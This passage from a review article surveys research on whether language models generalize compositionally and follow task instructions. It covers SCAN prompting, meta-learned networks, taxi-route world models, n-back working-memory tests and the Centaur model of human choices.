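*Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (2021) reported that general-purpose models could solve much of gSCAN. Many of the remaining errors were of a kind already known from SCAN and had little to do with the grid.

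### Splitting the command

Large language models solved SCAN without any training on it, but only with a particular kind of prompt. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of GPT-3 trained on code. The model saw 14 examples of translated commands, then had to translate the long commands from the length split. It got 16.7% right when the examples showed only the answers, and 16.2% when they also showed the reasoning.

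Zhou and colleagues then added eight examples of how to split a command into shorter ones. For "look around right thrice and walk twice", the model first listed "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It then translated these in order, and each answer went into the prompt for the next command. Accuracy rose to 99.7%, which left 13 errors. In about half of those, the model treated "after" as "and".

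The prompt that scored 16.2% contained the same 14 translation examples, which covered the meaning of every word. The model could therefore apply the rules to longer commands but did not break them into parts on its own. The prompt also made length easier to handle, because the model wrote "JUMP" * 2 instead of JUMP JUMP and a script expanded the result. Other versions of GPT-3 gained less from the same method and reached 76.0% and 60.7%.

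The review *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) takes such results as a sign that a model trained to predict text can learn from examples in its prompt to combine parts systematically. Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a network specifically for this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. In each training episode, the network saw a few examples from a small invented language and had to translate new expressions in it. Each episode used a different language, so the network could not succeed by memorising word meanings. Lake and Baroni presented the result as an answer to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued that neural networks cannot combine known parts systematically.

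Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) re-tested this method in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*. Their copy of the network scored 95.2% on the original test. But in 178 of the 200 test languages, the combination of rule types had already occurred in training, and only one language contained a new rule type. The network therefore mostly had to attach new words to familiar structures.

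When Willkomm and colleagues varied the structure, accuracy fell from 98.4% for inputs of two words to 64.5% for inputs of eight, although training had included both lengths. At nine words it was 16.3%. The network also almost always stopped after writing eight symbols, even when those eight were correct and more were needed. Length alone could explain these last two failures, but it could not explain why the network applied each of two rules correctly on its own and failed when it had to apply one to the result of the other. Willkomm and colleagues note that Lake and Baroni had themselves expected the method to work only for languages like those in training.

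### Made-up endings and human-written instructions

More recent work tests general language models on instructions they must combine within a prompt. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) defined endings for made-up words. In one prompt, "small" adds -il, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. The prompt then shows three of the four combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and asks for "big many wug". The definitions give wug-or-nak. A model that copies the nearest example would write wug-or-um.

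The endings change in every prompt, so a model cannot have memorised them. Of 17 open models, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight preferred the correct one and three fell in between. Size did not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B combined the definitions. Yang and colleagues also blocked the flow of information from single words to the answer. Blocking the requested word ("many") had a larger effect than blocking the misleading ending in the models that combined definitions, but a smaller effect in the models that copied.

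SmolLM2-1.7B initially gave the copied answer 82% of the probability it assigned to the two candidates. Yang and colleagues then continued its training on ordinary text with 3% similar exercises mixed in, and the copied answer's share fell almost to zero. They also trained five larger models on the same exercises. All five had perfect or near-perfect scores on the endings, but none improved on SCAN, and two got worse. The models had learned to combine definitions in the form they had practised.

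A change of wording can be enough to expose such limits. Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025), in *From Templates to Natural Language*, had models write code that places washers, screws and bridges on an eight-by-eight board. They trained six open models on instructions that a program had generated from templates. Then they tested them on instructions that people had written for the same kind of board. Simple boards held one arrangement of parts, and repeating boards held several copies of it. The scores are the percentage of boards that came out exactly right:

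| | Simple, template | Simple, human-written | Repeating, template | Repeating, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trained on templates | 98 | 68 | 100 | 54 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, no extra training | 95 | 88 | 98 | 60 |
| One person | – | 98 | – | 76 |

The person's score on repeating boards suggests that some of the human-written instructions were unclear. People often left out exact positions for these boards, and their wording differed more from the templates. A fair target for the models was therefore closer to 76% than to 100%, and both models fell well short of it.

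This study also includes a failure clearly caused by answer format. Before the extra training, another open model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0% on the simple boards. It broke the layout rules for its answer in 95% of cases, and the test software then ended the task. After training on templates, it broke none of these rules and scored 53%. The original score was therefore hardly evidence about whether the model could follow the instructions. Other errors came from misreading a phrase, as when Llama 3.3 70B wrote suitable code for one board but put "bottom left" in the wrong row.

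### New tasks from a sentence

All these tests combine familiar words or parts. In *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, Riveland and Pouget (2024) tested whether an instruction could enable a network to perform a whole task that it had never practised. They used 50 simple tasks from psychology laboratories. In one, two stimuli appear in different directions and the network has to respond towards the stronger one; in another, it has to respond towards the weaker one.

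Riveland and Pouget trained a recurrent network on 45 tasks, with 15 wordings of each instruction. A language model turned the written instruction into a vector, and the recurrent network received this vector together with the stimuli and produced the response. They then gave the network instructions for five tasks it had not been trained on. The best version was right 83% of the time on its first attempts at these tasks.

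For comparison, a network that received an arbitrary code for each task instead of an instruction scored 39%, because all the tasks share some requirements, such as waiting for a signal before responding. A network with a hand-made description of how the tasks relate scored 88%. When Riveland and Pouget swapped the instructions of two unseen tasks, the scores of the best versions fell the most, as expected if they relied on the instructions. In a harder test, Riveland and Pouget held back several tasks from the same family at once, and the best version's score dropped to 71%.

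The kind of language model mattered more than its size. With GPT-2, trained only to predict the next word, the network scored 57%. A simple count of the words in the instruction did better, at 64%. The 83% score came from SBERT, which had extra training on how the meanings of sentences relate.

Riveland and Pouget explain the transfer by the geometry of the vectors, meaning the distances and directions between them. Related tasks lay in a similar arrangement in the instruction vectors and in the activity of the recurrent network. Suppose that stimuli can reach the network through two channels, A and B. If the step from "strongest" to "weakest" is the same in both channels, the vector for an unseen task follows from three familiar ones:

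weakest in A = strongest in A + (weakest in B − strongest in B)

They tested this by giving the networks vectors combined this way. The network with arbitrary codes rose to 60%, and the networks with instruction vectors did far better. Because the experiment changes the network's input, it is stronger evidence of a link between geometry and behaviour than a resemblance between two sets of vectors would be. It also indicates a limit on transfer, since the unseen tasks were new arrangements of skills that the network had practised in the other 45 tasks, and recombining those skills would not supply a new one.

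### Taxi routes and detours

A model can also perform a task almost perfectly and fail when its surroundings change slightly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this with Manhattan taxi rides in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They wrote each route as a starting point, a destination and then a list of directions such as "east" and "north", and trained transformers from scratch to predict the next direction. One model learned from shortest routes and another from random walks through the streets.

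Almost every turn the models chose was legal. For pairs of places that had not appeared together in training, the shortest-route model found the shortest route 97% of the time. A probe could identify the current intersection from that model's activations with 91% accuracy.

Legal turns are weak evidence that a model has a correct map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A move is illegal only if the column is full, so a program that chose columns at random, with no record of the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

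They therefore introduced two stricter measures. A driver at the south-west corner of a square block can reach the north-east corner by going "north, east" or "east, north", and the same directions are legal from there after either route. Sequence compression measures whether the model treats two such routes alike. The model makes an error if it accepts "east, south" after one route and rejects it after the other.

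Sequence distinction measures whether the model can tell different places apart. Suppose a driver can go north to one corner or east to another. A street runs east from each corner, but the one from the second corner ends after one block. "East" is then legal from both corners, while "east, east" is legal only from the first, so only the longer sequence reveals the difference. Recall is the share of these real differences that the model detects, and precision is the share of the differences it draws that are real.

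| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% (rounded) | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Random walks | 100% (rounded) | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| A perfect map | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by each model's routes. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or would have to pass over other streets. Occasional errors in an otherwise correct map could not explain this, because when they added random errors at the same rate to routes from the real map, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan's actual streets.

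To create detours, they sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving a route to the destination. Without detours, 99% of the shortest-route model's drives were legal from start to finish. This fell to 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of a detour, and to 8% at a 10% chance. For the random-walk model, 97% of drives were still legal when half of its turns were detours.

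The shortest-route model's performance may have collapsed partly because its training data never included a taxi off its best route, and partly because its map was poor. The random-walk model performed well despite its incoherent map, so incoherence alone does not predict failure. That model's robustness is more consistent with its high distinction scores than with its middling compression score.

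Language models showed a similar gap on seating puzzles for three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. But a model trained on artificial Othello games did well on both measures, while one trained on tournament games did badly. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used the taxi data again, with a model that also learned to predict its own next internal state. This model's map was more consistent, and the model scored 0.71 on a similar measure of compression.

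### From orbits to forces

Detours test a finished model on the task it was trained for. The later paper *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines what a model learns next by studying its inductive bias, the way a learner tends to extend a few examples to new cases. If a model has learned how planets move, a few examples of gravitational force should lead it towards the right law.

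They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. Then they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out the distance. The search did return Newton's law for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

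The comparison favours that second model. A planet's mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the transformer may have had no good way to infer the mass. This could explain some wrong forces, but it does not explain formulas that leave out distance.

The researchers also labelled every Othello board position 0 or 1 at random, trained a model on some of the labels and checked whether it gave the same label to different games that had reached the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one without that training scored 0.71. The Othello-trained models tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves, even when the discs lay differently. That is enough to predict a legal move but not to answer a new question, such as which player has more discs.

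### What counts as out of distribution

In the taxi study and the first SCAN study, the researchers knew every example in the training set and could say exactly what was new. Nobody can do this for a model trained on much of the web. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty and starts with a small model. That model was trained on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no spelling mistakes, so a story with typos is new to it. For larger models, one can estimate how much the training data and the test overlap. *OODBench* (2026), which tests models that process images and text, estimated that for at least 90% of open models, no more than 5% of the test material overlapped with the training data.

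A test with low overlap may still require nothing new. The languages in Lake and Baroni's later test were all new to the network, but Willkomm and colleagues found that nearly all of the languages' structures were familiar. Drawing fresh definitions for every prompt, as Yang and colleagues did, rules out memorised answers, but the model's training may still have included many puzzles of the same form.

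SCAN is now a doubtful test of transfer for new models. Lake and Baroni put the commands and their translations online, so they may have entered a model's training data, and the model could then answer from memory. Such contamination probably does not explain the result of Zhou and colleagues, because a model that had memorised the translations should have scored more than 16.7% with the ordinary prompt. But if a newer model scored 100% with that prompt, its score would not show whether it had learned the rules or memorised the answers.

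## The n-back memory test: misunderstood instructions or limited memory

When a model fails a transfer test, its score alone doesn't show whether it misread the instruction or understood it and could not carry it out. Researchers have disagreed about exactly this in the case of the n-back task, which psychologists use to measure working memory, the short-term store that keeps information available while a person works with it. A person sees a stream of letters, one at a time, and has to say whether each letter is the same as the one n steps earlier. For the letters k, t, k, r, r, the correct answers are:

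| Letter | 1-back: compare with | Answer | 2-back: compare with | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | none | different | none | different |
| t | k | different | none | different |
| k | t | different | k | identical |
| r | k | different | t | different |
| r | r | identical | k | different |

### The claim of a memory limit

Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5 50 sequences of 24 letters for each of 1-back, 2-back and 3-back. Eight letters in each sequence were matches. The model had to reply "m" to a match and a dash to anything else. Because a model that always replied with a dash would be right two-thirds of the time, the researchers relied on a measure called sensitivity, or d′:

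d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of matches that the model reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that it reports as matches. The function z converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, while a hit rate of 69% with a false-alarm rate of 31% gives about 1.

GPT-3.5's d′ fell steeply as n increased, to about 1 at 3-back. Gong and colleagues had chosen 1 as their threshold, so they concluded that the model had a working-memory capacity of about 3. Its d′ still declined when they told it after each letter whether its last answer had been right. People's performance also drops markedly at 3-back. The researchers suggested that the model's architecture might cause the limit and that its memory might work like human memory in some respects. GPT-4 did far better, but they did not test it beyond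 3-back because of the cost.

A memory limit of this kind would be surprising in a language model, because its input still contains the whole sequence, whereas a person has to remember letters that have vanished from the screen. The instruction was also badly worded. It asked for an "m" when the letter was "the same as the previous two letter(s) ago", which a reader could take to mean either of the last two letters. Performance also declined in a version that had clearer wording and asked the model to explain its answers, so the wording cannot be the whole cause.

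### Scoring against a rival rule

In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) used the same sequences but changed the form of the answer. The model had to name both letters it was comparing, as in "r and t are different". In the fourth row of the table above, "different" is correct under both rules, but a model following the 2-back rule would name t and one following the 1-back rule would name k. Each trial also began with a demonstration, a separate sequence of 24 letters with all the correct answers.

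These are the percentages of answers in which each model named the right earlier letter:

| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100 | 9 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 14 | 17 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 15 | 20 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 100 | 14 | 22 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 | 57 | 36 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 51 | 43 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 100 | 81 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 99 | 93 |

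All eight models date from 2023 and 2024. Hu and Lewis divided them into a weak group of four, a middle group of two and a strong group of two, and studied one model from each group more closely.

In the 2-back task, Qwen 1.5 14B, the weakest model, almost always named the letter immediately before the current one, which would have been correct in the 1-back task. Hu and Lewis point out that if a person made such systematic errors, psychologists would conclude that the person had misunderstood the task.

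They then measured how plausible each model found the answers to different tasks:

P(n, m) = average log p(letter m steps back | instructions for n-back)

To calculate P(2, 1), for example, they gave the model instructions for 2-back, followed by a sequence with answers that fitted the 1-back rule. They then averaged the log probabilities that the model assigned to the retrieved letters. Log probabilities are negative, and values closer to zero mean that the model gave the answers higher probability. If P(2, 1) is higher than P(2, 2), the model favours 1-back answers despite the 2-back instructions.

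With the 2-back instructions, Qwen 1.5 14B rated 1-back answers as the most likely, with or without a demonstration. The demonstration narrowed the gap for both 2-back and 3-back answers, so it did not clearly point the model to the right rule. Gemma 2 27B, from the middle group, favoured 1-back answers without a demonstration and 2-back answers with one. Llama 3.1 70B favoured 2-back answers with the instructions alone. The results for 3-back were similar.

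The measure doesn't completely isolate the effect of the instructions, because each set of answers followed one rule. By the later letters, the model also had many earlier answers as examples of that rule. This makes the result for Qwen 1.5 14B more striking, because the 2-back rule did not rank first even after a long run of 2-back answers.

### Losing the rule partway through

Gemma 2 27B averaged 57% on the 2-back task, but its answers changed during the sequence. Hu and Lewis calculated accuracy separately for each position and found that the model gave mostly 2-back answers at first, then more 1-back than 2-back answers from about halfway. In the 3-back task, it soon gave more 2-back answers than correct ones. Hu and Lewis describe GPT-3.5, the model behind the original claim, as drifting in the same way.

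The researchers suspected that the model's earlier mistakes were causing later ones. To test this, they wrote 1-back answers into the start of the record, as if Gemma 2 27B had given them, and let the model continue. The more of these answers they planted, the more often the model went on to give 1-back answers, despite the instructions and the demonstration. Planting correct answers did not increase its use of the correct rule to the same degree. If the model had only been imitating the preceding answers, both kinds should have had about the same effect, so it seems to have had a separate tendency towards the 1-back pattern.

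Drift resembles goal neglect in people because the model follows the rule in its early answers but not in later ones. But the mistakes the model writes stay in its input and help cause more mistakes.

Models may also lose track of a rule they have to work out for themselves. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a participant sorts cards by number, shape or colour, learns from feedback which rule applies and has to notice when it changes. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave models a version with 102 cards, where each rule lasted for 10 to 15 cards. For some models, accuracy rose slightly after a rule change, then dropped sharply while the new rule still applied. Even with a prompt that spelled out a strategy, no model scored above 53%, compared with 77% for healthy adults. This is weaker evidence of drift than the n-back result, because a model with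 such low accuracy may never have found the rule.

### From 1-back to 10-back

Hu and Lewis also tested Llama 3.1 70B on longer distances. It named the right letter in 75% of answers at 8-back, 66% at 9-back and 57% at 10-back. When the prompt also included demonstrations of all the easier tasks, starting with 1-back, the scores rose to 80%, 80% and 72%.

These figures seem to include all 24 letters of each sequence, since they correspond to whole numbers out of 1,200 answers. In the 10-back task, the right answer for the first ten letters is "none". If the model got all of those right, it answered only about 26% of the other 14 correctly, or 51% with the extra demonstrations. Guessing among the 20 letters used in the task would give 5%.

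The log-probability measure shows more clearly which rule the model was following. In every task from 1-back to 9-back, the model assigned the highest probability to the answers for the instructed distance. The probability fell for answers further from that distance in either direction, so at 6-back the model gave 5-back and 7-back answers a higher probability than 2-back answers. Hu and Lewis take this pattern as a sign that the model understood the task. It also fits a model that can locate the approximate position but has trouble finding the exact one.

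### Practice as people get it

Participants in n-back experiments usually practise with an experimenter first. Hu and Lewis imitated this by giving models practice sequences of four letters, followed by corrections. A model had ten attempts to answer two practice sequences in a row without a mistake, after which it could start the real test.

Qwen 1.5 14B never passed either the 2-back or the 3-back test. Hu and Lewis take this as further evidence that it did not understand the task, because four letters place little demand on memory. But their published 2-back dialogue fits a 1-back misreading less well than their main results do. In sequences of the form A-B-A-C, the model always missed the match at the third letter. In sequences of the form A-B-C-B, it always correctly said that the last letter matched the one two back. A model strictly applying the 1-back rule would have compared the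 last B with C and answered "different". Qwen 1.5 14B may have copied the last line of an earlier example, or it may have responded to the repeated letter without counting how far back it was.

The practice sequences did not help the other models much. Gemma 2 27B improved by four points on 2-back and lost five on 3-back. Llama 3.1 70B stayed at 99% on 2-back but fell from 93% to 62% on 3-back. The short exchanges seem to have conveyed the 3-back task less well than a full worked sequence, so how well a model appears to understand a task also depends on how the tester explains it.

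### A habit that looks like a misunderstanding

Scoring the answers against a rival rule separates kinds of failure that an average score would combine. If nearly all the errors fit another rule from the start, the model has probably misunderstood the instruction. Scattered errors are more likely to come from trouble finding or comparing the letters. A model may also drift from one rule to another during the test, even if it understood the instruction at first.

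Consistent errors do not prove a misunderstanding, however. Text often repeats what came just before, so a language model may have a strong tendency to copy recent letters. This could make it name the previous letter every time, even if its activations correctly represented the 2-back rule. Hu and Lewis did not probe for the rule, intervene on the models' activations, or ask the models to explain the task in their own words.

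One of their extra experiments required models to list the recent letters before comparing them, in the form "current: r, 1 back: k, 2 back: t". Accuracy rose sharply, even in the weak group. The list may have made the instruction clearer, but it also interrupted any habit of naming the previous letter straight away. It also made the search easier, because a model could copy each list from the one before and shift it by one place. The result is therefore evidence against a fixed memory limit, but it does not show whether the models had misunderstood the instruction or were following a habit.

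Later studies looked inside models for the cause of the decline. *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024) linked it to attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier parts of its input. On this account, a model spreads its attention over neighbouring letters and retrieves the wrong one. But Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, found that a two-layer transformer trained on such tasks could learn to do them perfectly, so the architecture does not impose the limit that Gong and colleagues had suspected. Xiong and colleagues instead found that language models mix the contents of several remembered items together.

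Dongyu Gong, who was first author on the original ChatGPT study, then tested both explanations on 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026). Each prompt contained an instruction and three solved sequences. It also showed the correct answers to all earlier letters, so the models could not drift because of their own mistakes. Performance still declined, from a median d′ of 2.57 at 1-back to 0.52 at 6-back.

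Misunderstood instructions do not explain most of this decline. Gong checked which n-back rule best fitted each model's answers at each distance from 1-back to 6-back. The instructed rule fitted best in 76 of 90 cases, and the exceptions were all small models at 4-back or above. Errors were concentrated on lures, which are letters that match one at a nearby but wrong distance. In the 2-back task, models typically reported a match for 79% of lures, which matched the letter 1 or 3 steps back, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

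A single error on a lure can look like an answer to the 1-back task. The full set of answers is more informative, because a model that followed the 1-back rule would also miss most real 2-back matches. Gong's models typically detected about 80% of real matches at 2-back and 3-back.

Gong also trained a probe to tell matches from lures. In the 2-back task, it correctly identified 95% of the lures that a typical model had mistaken for matches. The activations therefore contained information that the model had failed to use. Gong also halved the information about the letters at every earlier position except the correct one. This raised d′ by a median of 0.60, while focusing the model's attention more sharply raised it by only 0.05. Removing an equally large random part of the activations had almost no effect.

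The experiment shows that a model can give wrong n-back answers even when the information needed for the right ones is present, but not that the model represented the instruction itself. The probe read how far back the matching letter was, and a model might compute that distance whatever the instruction said. Gong's 15 models also include none of Hu and Lewis's eight, and they had three solved sequences to learn from. It is therefore still unknown whether Qwen 1.5 14B represented the 2-back rule, although misunderstanding remains the simplest explanation for its long runs of 1-back answers.

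### Newer models

Some later models made the same kind of error. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, tested models from the Qwen2.5 family on a version with positions on a grid instead of letters. The strength of the models' preference for "match" fitted the 1-back rule better than the 2-back or 3-back rule, whichever of the three the instructions gave. Gong had found that Qwen2.5 models mostly followed the instructed rule with letters. The solved sequences in Gong's prompts may explain the difference, since Liang and colleagues gave only instructions, but the two tasks also differed in other ways.

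De Langis and colleagues gave six open models from 2024 the letter version with 30 different wordings of the prompt. The models averaged between 68% and 89% accuracy on 2-back, where people score about 91%. The same models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, compared with about seven for a person, so simple storage was not the problem. The researchers suggest that the models have trouble updating information. They did not check whether the n-back answers fit other rules the models might have followed, so some of the errors may have come from misunderstood instructions.

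3-back is no longer difficult for the strongest models of 2026. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with 50 people on ten memory tasks, including n-back up to 3-back. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and even much smaller models such as Qwen3-8B scored close to 100% on n-back. Telling the models to imitate a person with limited memory generally did little to make their scores more human. The models make almost no errors to compare with a rival rule, so testers would need longer distances or longer sequences to find out how they fail.

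## Centaur: accurate predictions with the instructions removed

Researchers have also trained language models to predict what people do in psychology experiments, including the n-back task. The best-known of these models, Centaur, predicted people's choices better than specialised psychological models did. Critics then removed the instructions from its prompts and found that it often still outperformed the specialised models. They concluded that Centaur relied on a shortcut, but a later study of similar models suggests that the instructions may mostly have repeated what the rest of the prompt revealed.

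### Ten million choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains text transcripts of 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made 10.7 million choices. Each person's transcript begins with the experiment's instructions, then records what the person saw on each trial, which key they pressed and, in many experiments, what happened next. Double angle brackets mark each choice. The researchers trained the model on data from 90% of the participants and kept the rest for testing. They trained it only to predict the choices, so it was rewarded for matching the participants and not for carrying out the instructions.

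To score a prediction, the researchers took the probability p that the model had given to the participant's actual choice and calculated the negative log-likelihood:

score = −ln p

If the model gives the choice a probability of one half, the score is 0.69. At 90% it is 0.11 and at 10% it is 2.30, so lower scores are better. These are the averages in four tests:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
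|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar experiment with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar kind of experiment with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur's average of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the participant's actual choice, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Psychologists developed each specialised model for one kind of behaviour, such as weighing up gambles or learning from rewards. Centaur beat them in all but one of the familiar experiments.

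The other three rows test transfer. In the second, participants played a game about magic carpets, which the training data had contained as a story about spaceships searching for treasure. In the third, they chose among three options, whereas the training data contained similar experiments with two options and others with more than three. The fourth tests logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had left out of the training data. They concluded that Centaur can predict and simulate behaviour in "any experiment expressible in natural language". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) responds that nobody can judge such results without carefully examining the training data.

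In these tests, Centaur predicted one choice at a time, with the person's real earlier choices in its prompt. It could so adapt to individual habits during the session, while each specialised model used one set of parameters for everybody. In three experiments, Binz and colleagues also had Centaur complete whole sessions in which its own earlier choices replaced the person's. In one, it averaged 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8. Namazova, Musslick and colleagues (2025) nevertheless considered its ability to generate behaviour largely untested.

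### The shortcut argument

People's choices in a long session often depend on their earlier ones. One person may tend to press the same key repeatedly, while another may tend to alternate. Xie and Zhu (2025) argued in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage came from such patterns.

Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did when the task information was removed and the earlier choices were kept. In other tasks, it underperformed when the task information was kept and the earlier choices were removed. This second result is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because earlier choices are also information about the person, and any good predictor would lose accuracy without them.

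Liu and Ding (2025) pointed out in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* that Centaur might have produced the first result by inferring the task from the rest of the prompt, so they removed more of it.

### Three altered prompts

Liu and Ding used the four tasks on which Centaur had captured human behaviour best. In one of them, the gardening task, participants decide whether to plant trees in a north or a south garden. According to the instruction, the trees differ in leafiness and branchiness, one key accepts a tree and another rejects it, and the aim is to learn which type grows best in each garden. A record of the session follows the instruction. In one trial, the participant rejected a tree with a leafiness of 4 and a branchiness of 1 in the north garden and got no points. The record also includes the 50 points that planting it would have earned.

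The researchers gave Centaur three altered versions of each prompt. In the first, they deleted the instruction and kept the record. In the second, they kept only the choices, which were a series of keys. In the third, they kept the record but replaced the instruction with one that began, "You must always output the character J". This new instruction applied wherever double angle brackets opened a choice, and it required the model to ignore any constraints of meaning or grammar and to put this rule above all others.

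A model that followed the instruction would give J a probability close to 1, so it would score very poorly whenever the participant had chosen something else. For the other two versions, Liu and Ding expected a model that understood and followed the task to score about as well as guessing.

Centaur did much better than that. It beat the specialised models on all four tasks, and Llama on two of them, both without the instruction and with the order to output J. With only the choices, it still beat the specialised models on two tasks. But on every task, it predicted people's choices significantly better with the intact prompt than with any of the altered versions.

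Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. They accept that the model is sensitive to context and suggest that the intact prompts may have helped because they resembled the training data.

Their expectation for the first version seems too strict. Someone who read only the record of the gardening task would learn within a few lines that there are two gardens, trees with two features, and points to win or lose. They could then make sensible predictions without the instruction, and so might a model that would have understood the instruction if it had been included.

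### A low bar

The specialised models were also easy to beat on these four tasks. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran Centaur again with full and reduced prompts. The table combines their results with the scores that Binz and colleagues had published for Llama and the specialised models:

| Task | Guessing | Specialised model | Llama, full prompt | Centaur, full prompt | Centaur, no instruction | Centaur, choices only |
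|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Learning several reward tasks | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Finding the best of many options | 3.40 | 2.76 | 2.45 | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.62 |
| Judging a value from several cues | 2.20 | 1.92 | 1.28 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.94 |

In the gardening task, the specialised model did worse than chance, so Centaur could have beaten it by guessing. Llama beat the specialised models on all four tasks without any training on Psych-101. Beating these models is therefore poor evidence that Centaur had found a clever shortcut.

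Guessing is a better baseline. Given only the choices, Centaur did no better than guessing in the gardening task but clearly better in the other three, where the pattern of earlier choices evidently helps to predict the next one.

Two details make the comparison inexact. Oh and Gobet's choices-only prompts also listed the possible answers, but Liu and Ding's did not. Centaur also scored 0.49 with the full gardening prompt in Oh and Gobet's run, whereas Binz and colleagues reported 0.38. Oh and Gobet used newer versions of several software packages and could not trace such differences to any one of them.

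### How much information survives

Oh and Gobet also trained fourteen smaller models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101 and studied eight of them with reduced prompts. They divided each prompt into four kinds of information: the instruction, the stimuli (what the participant saw), the feedback after each choice, and the choices.

They then reduced the prompts in three steps. First they removed the instruction. Next they masked the content of the stimuli and feedback, so that "85 points" became "some points", but kept the layout of every trial and added a short list of the possible answers. Finally they removed the trial descriptions too, leaving the list and the choice history.

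The masked prompts test a subtler form of the shortcut argument. A model might need the usual arrangement of stimulus, choice and feedback to predict the next choice, but not use the content of the stimulus or feedback. Such a model would predict choices as well from masked prompts as from full ones.

To compare experiments with different numbers of options, Oh and Gobet calculated information retention:

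R = (guessing score − score with reduced prompt) / (guessing score − score with full prompt)

R is 1 if the model loses nothing and 0 if it does no better than guessing. It is negative if the model does worse than guessing, which can happen when it is confident and wrong. For Centaur without the instruction, the second row of the table above gives:

R = (1.10 − 0.66) / (1.10 − 0.57) = 0.44 / 0.53 = 0.83

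Centaur therefore kept 83% of its advantage over guessing in that task. For the eight smaller models, the averages over 27 experiments were:

| Prompt | Average R |
|---|---|
| Full | 1.00 |
| Instruction removed | 0.84 |
| Content of stimuli and feedback masked | −0.12 |
| Choice history alone | −0.26 |

Each step lowered the average in all eight models. Oh and Gobet conclude that neither the choice history nor the layout of the trials is enough to explain the models' accuracy. The models depended mainly on what the participants had seen and what had happened after their choices.

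This answers the strongest version of the shortcut argument, but the negative averages make the choice history look less useful than it is. With the history alone, the models did at least as well as guessing in 20 of the 26 experiments where Oh and Gobet show this comparison. A few very low values pull the average down. In one learning experiment, Centaur's full-prompt score was only 0.19 better than guessing. Dividing its poor score on the choice history by this small number gives an R of about −7.

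The median is less sensitive to such cases. Centaur's published scores give a median R of about 0.25 with the choice history alone, so in a typical experiment the earlier choices preserved about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Xie and Zhu were right that patterns in these choices contribute to Centaur's predictions, but in most experiments they account for less than half of its advantage.

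### Why the instruction adds so little

Oh and Gobet attribute 12.5% of the total loss to the instruction and 75.7% to the content of the stimuli and feedback. These shares depend on the order of removal. When they deleted the instruction, the model could still use the trials to compensate. They did not test a full instruction with masked trials, so the instruction's share might have been larger if they had removed the content first.

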